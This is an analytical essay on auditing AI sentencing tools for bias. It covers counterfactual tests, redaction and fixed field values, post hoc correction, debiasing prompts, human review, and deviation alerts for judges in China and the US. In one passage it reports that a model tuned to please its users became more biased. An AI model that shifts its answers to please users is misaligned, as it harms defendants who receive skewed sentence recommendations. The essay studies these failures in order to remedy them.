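People can easily come to treat a forecast as a recommendation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission states that the averages in JSIN, its database of past sentences, are not its recommendation for any case, but it cannot control how much weight a judge gives them. In Shanghai, according to Wu and Lin, prosecutors may show a suspect the system's predicted sentence, such as three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the prediction includes extra months for an arrest, a suspect who accepts the offer helps make that prediction come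 true. An auditor should therefore classify a tool by how people use its number, whatever the supplier calls it.

### Five questions for each finding

When people treat a model's output as a recommendation, the auditor can ask five questions about each significant effect:

1. Does the law make the factor relevant to the length of the sentence? If so, the auditor only needs to check that the effect stays within what the law allows.
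2. Does the factor stand in for facts missing from the file? The auditor can add those facts to both versions and repeat the test. If the gap falls from eight months to three, about five months came from the model's guesses about those facts, and a fuller file will prevent them. The other three months need another remedy.
3. How large is the effect in months, for one defendant and in total? One month is small beside the differences between human judges, but if a tool adds a month for each of 10,000 arrested defendants, the total is 833 years.
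4. Does the effect persist with other wordings and other models? *DeFrame* (2026), a paper on how framing affects bias tests, reviews earlier research in which measured bias varied substantially with the style of the prompt. If only the court's own model shows the effect, switching models may be the cheapest remedy.
5. Who bears the effect? Suppose that 80% of unemployed defendants and 40% of employed ones are under arrest, and that the model adds three months for an arrest. Unemployed defendants then get 1.2 months more on average, even if changing employment alone has no effect on the model.

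An effect is unfair, whoever bears it, if it has no basis in law, exceeds the court's threshold, and persists both when the file is complete and when the text is reworded. The fifth question helps decide which effects to fix first. An effect that falls mainly on poor defendants adds to disadvantages they already have, while the effect of a judge's age falls on whoever happens to get that judge.

The judge's age is also the easiest case to assess. It reveals nothing about the crime, so a fuller description of the fraud could not justify the longer sentences that most models gave when the judge was older. For court level and compulsory measures, the published results leave the second question open, so an auditor should repeat those tests with complete files before choosing a remedy.

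### Changing what the model reads

The simplest remedy is to delete the judge, court and detention fields. This works well for the judge's age, since nothing else in a normal file reveals it. Court level is harder to hide, because a model can infer it from the court's name, as Hu and colleagues did, or from the case number or appeal instructions. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* warns that uneven redaction may remove facts that explain a result while leaving clues such as a postcode or an employer. An auditor can check for such clues by asking a model to guess the court level from the redacted files. If 70% of the files come from primary courts, a model could be right 70% of the time by always guessing "primary", so 90% accuracy would show that the redaction has failed.

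Deleting the detention dates causes another problem, because they are needed to calculate the credit for time served. When a judge imposes a sentence of "time served", for example, the U.S. Sentencing Commission works out its length from the dates in custody. If the start date is missing or unclear, the Commission records one day, so a defendant who spent eight months in jail could appear in the data with a one-day sentence. A court can avoid this problem by having the model recommend the declared sentence from a file without the dates, then having an ordinary program subtract the credit.

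Removing a field from the training data can also shift its effect onto another field. Suppose intermediate courts add two months for no lawful reason, and they hear 80% of large frauds but only 20% of small ones. A model trained without the court field will attribute part of the extra two months to the amount stolen. It will overestimate the difference between sentences for large and small frauds by (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2 months, even in primary courts.

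The court can give a field the same value in every file instead of deleting it, for example by describing every case as one before a primary court. The model then gets a normal-looking file, and defendants with the same facts get the same recommendation. But someone has to choose the value. If the model recommends 120 months for the primary court and 128 for the intermediate court, the choice between them changes every recommended sentence by eight months. The altered file is also false, so the court should use it only as a working copy and keep a record of the change. Other details can still reveal the original value, such as the name of a detention house in a file that now says "bail".

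Averaging avoids choosing a single value. The software runs the case once for each court and takes the mean, here 124 months. This treats both defendants alike, but it spreads an unjustified increase across everyone instead of removing it, and the defendant in the primary court now gets four more months. Each added factor also multiplies the number of runs. Three court levels, two compulsory measures, two judge genders and two judge ages require 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 runs per case.

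For court level, using one fixed value is probably better than averaging, as long as the file is complete. The obvious choice is the value whose recommendations are closest to what the sentencing rules require for a set of agreed test cases. This remedy is unproven and would still need a new audit on the court's own files.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

A court could also leave the case file unchanged and subtract the measured effect from the model's answer. Girvan tried a correction of this kind on human decisions in *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing*, using records of 222,035 sentenced offences in Oregon. In cases up to 2014, the odds of prison were about twice as high for people officials had recorded as Hispanic as for white people with similar offences and criminal records. There was no such difference for people officials had recorded as white but who probably identified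 as Hispanic, which suggests that the officials' perception mattered.

In a thought experiment, Girvan then removed the estimated effect from predictions for later cases. The corrected predictions contained about 250 fewer prison sentences for Hispanic defendants than the judges had imposed, and about 500 fewer than the uncorrected predictions.

One of Girvan's conditions for such a correction is that the groups have no unknown differences that could explain the gap. Court records rarely meet this condition fully, but a counterfactual audit does, because the two files differ only in the field under test. Another condition, that the correction reflect how the effect varies between cases, is harder to meet with a language model. If the model adds 40 months in one fraud case out of five and nothing in the rest, the average effect is eight months. Subtracting eight months from every sentence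 would leave the affected defendant with 32 months too many and the other four with eight too few. The court would also have to measure the effect again whenever the supplier updated the model.

### Instructions and training

Telling the model to ignore the court's level is easy, but there is little good evidence that such instructions work. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no debiasing prompt strategy consistently broke the link, across models, between a model's underlying bias and the bias in its answers. Those tests concerned traits such as age, nationality and religion, so an instruction about courts might work better, but a court would need to confirm that in its own audit. JudiFair's general rule about unmentioned factors did not stop most models from reacting to a high court.

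*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two more elaborate prompts for AI systems that grade other models' answers. One warns the model about a specific bias, and the other has it review its first judgment for bias and then reconsider it. The paper measures success mostly by how often the model picks the correct answer. A sentencing case has no such answer, so an auditor would instead have to check whether the prompt shrinks the gap between courts without making the sentences worse in other ways, such as by leading the model to ignore a lawful aggravating fact.

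Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to both versions of a prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares four ways to do this, using pairs of prompts that differ in gender or race. Its baseline model, trained only to be helpful, became more biased. A supplier that tunes a sentencing model to please its users could therefore worsen an existing bias. The same approach could use pairs that differ in court level, but the files would have to be complete, or the training would also suppress inferences that a forecasting tool needs.

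The paper's method for scoring open-ended answers would be useful for auditing drafting systems like the one in Shenzhen. It uses another model to check, among other things, whether an answer's substance would stay the same if the trait changed and whether the answer comments on the trait unprompted. An auditor could apply both checks to the reasons a model drafts for an arrested defendant and for a bailed one.

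### Human review

A recommendation of 128 months looks plausible for a large fraud. Nothing on the screen shows that the model would have recommended 120 in another court, so even a careful judge is unlikely to notice the effect. Anchoring makes this worse by pulling the judge's own view of the right sentence toward the recommendation. Wu and Lin add that when responsibility is shared, the judge, the prosecutor and the developer can each blame the system for a wrong sentence.

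Two proposed remedies are for judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, and for the defence to get access to the tools. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* describes pilots in Singapore's small claims courts where the software reportedly withholds its suggestions until a person has written an outline. Writing the outline first should reduce anchoring, but small claims involve no prison sentences and the article reports no measured effect.

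The software could also show the judge the paired answers, 120 months and 128 months, and prompt the judge to identify the facts that justify the difference. That would give the judge information that isn't in the file. The check would still fail if the judge, like the model, tended to give higher sentences in intermediate courts and so saw nothing odd in the difference. Human review is therefore useful alongside a corrected model, but it is a weak substitute for correcting the model.

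### Showing judges their own deviation

Software can also compare judges with their colleagues. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, but a few departed from it significantly, some for several offences. Wu Yuhao proposes respecting the discretion of judges who stay close to the pattern, and identifying and correcting the deviations of the others.

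Chinese courts have used alerts of this kind for years. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning", used mainly to monitor criminal sentences, that went to a judge's superiors when a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases. According to the Jamestown Foundation, each court can decide in advance which kinds of cases its system flags. The system can send the warning to a higher court, where a person assesses the case.

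Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork that judges must justify a deviation to their court's leaders before they can proceed. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, especially because internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. Judges in one Jiangsu court called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice". Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, similarly argues that constant digital supervision encourages uniformity in form only. Neither source measures how often judges change a justified sentence to avoid an alert, so the size of the problem is unknown.

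American proposals put less pressure on the judge. Nguyen and Ridgeway suggest giving judges regular reports that compare their sentences with a benchmark based on colleagues' sentences in similar cases. The reports would also point to choices that might bring a judge closer to the benchmark, such as house arrest or electronic monitoring instead of jail. Using data on 424 Pennsylvania judges, they estimate that the state's incarceration rate would fall by two percentage points if the 20% of judges most inclined to incarcerate moved halfway to their benchmarks. The estimate assumes that judges would respond to the reports, but the study doesn't test that assumption.

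Nguyen and Ridgeway left the defendant's race out of their benchmark because adjusting for it would excuse a judge who punished one race more harshly. They left out whether the defendant went to trial so as not to legitimise a penalty for exercising the right to trial. They also left out the county, which lets judges across the state serve as comparisons and prevents harsh local habits from becoming the standard. Where the law grants a discount for pleading guilty, however, not adjusting for trials could make a judge who hears many of them look harsh for applying the law.

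The best test of feedback so far is an American pilot that randomly assigned federal court districts to two groups. From March 2023, probation officers in 31 districts added JSIN data on similar cases to the reports judges read before sentencing, according to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023). Officers in the control districts left the data out for two years. The Federal Judicial Center's *Annual Report 2025* lists the evaluation of the pilot's effect on disparities as in progress.

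Judges in the control districts could still look up the data themselves, which may make the measured effect too small. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025* counts more than 16,000 users of JSIN that year, though many were not judges. The pilot also tests information about similar cases nationwide, not reports on a judge's own record.

### When the benchmark repeats an old mistake

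Suppose nine of ten judges in a courthouse add three months to the sentences of defendants who were arrested, with no lawful reason for doing so, and the tenth does not. Software that learns from their judgments will treat the extra months as normal and flag the tenth judge as too lenient. If that judge starts adding the months too, the disparity disappears and the error applies to every arrested defendant. Wu and Lin warn more generally that AI trained on biased decisions may entrench existing injustice.

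*人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of deviation detection, shows how easily this could happen. Its model learned to predict sentences from 460,486 judgments and uses the consensus in past judgments as its standard. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, which is far too few to show how often the software flags a justified sentence. They would also have needed to examine unflagged cases to find errors that most judges share.

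Some differences between the sentences in similar cases are also desirable. In *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, Zhou Shaohua (2020) argues that no two cases are exactly the same. He distinguishes unreasonable disparity from reasonable differences, which keep the punishment proportionate and do more justice in the individual case. An alert based only on distance from the average can't make this distinction. If it always flags the 5% of sentences furthest from the forecast, it will also label some judgments deviant however closely judges agree.

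Even the choice of average can mislead. JSIN now lets users include sentences without imprisonment, which partly answers the criticism from Carlton Fields, but its default still excludes them. If half of the defendants in a category get probation and half get 18 months, the default average is 18 months, while the average for all of them is nine. A judge who gives nine months would look lenient against the default average despite matching the average for the whole category.

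These problems are a reason to change the benchmark and the alert while still showing judges the comparison. The benchmark could leave out arrest and court level, as Nguyen and Ridgeway leave out county, as long as random assignment or detailed case facts make the judges' caseloads comparable. In the courthouse above, the gap would then be a reason to examine the nine judges as well as the tenth. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, favours a gentler design for China, in which sentencing guidelines come first and judges consult past cases as a supplement, as courts in countries such as Canada, Japan and Israel have done.

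An alert could go to the judge alone, after the judge has written a provisional sentence. Girvan suggests something similar for suspected ethnic bias, where software would notify the judge and prompt them to reconsider. Courts could run a randomised trial comparing this with alerts sent to the judge's superiors. A fall in disparity could also mean that judges had given up justified exceptions, so experienced judges from elsewhere should read both versions of each changed sentence without knowing which came first.
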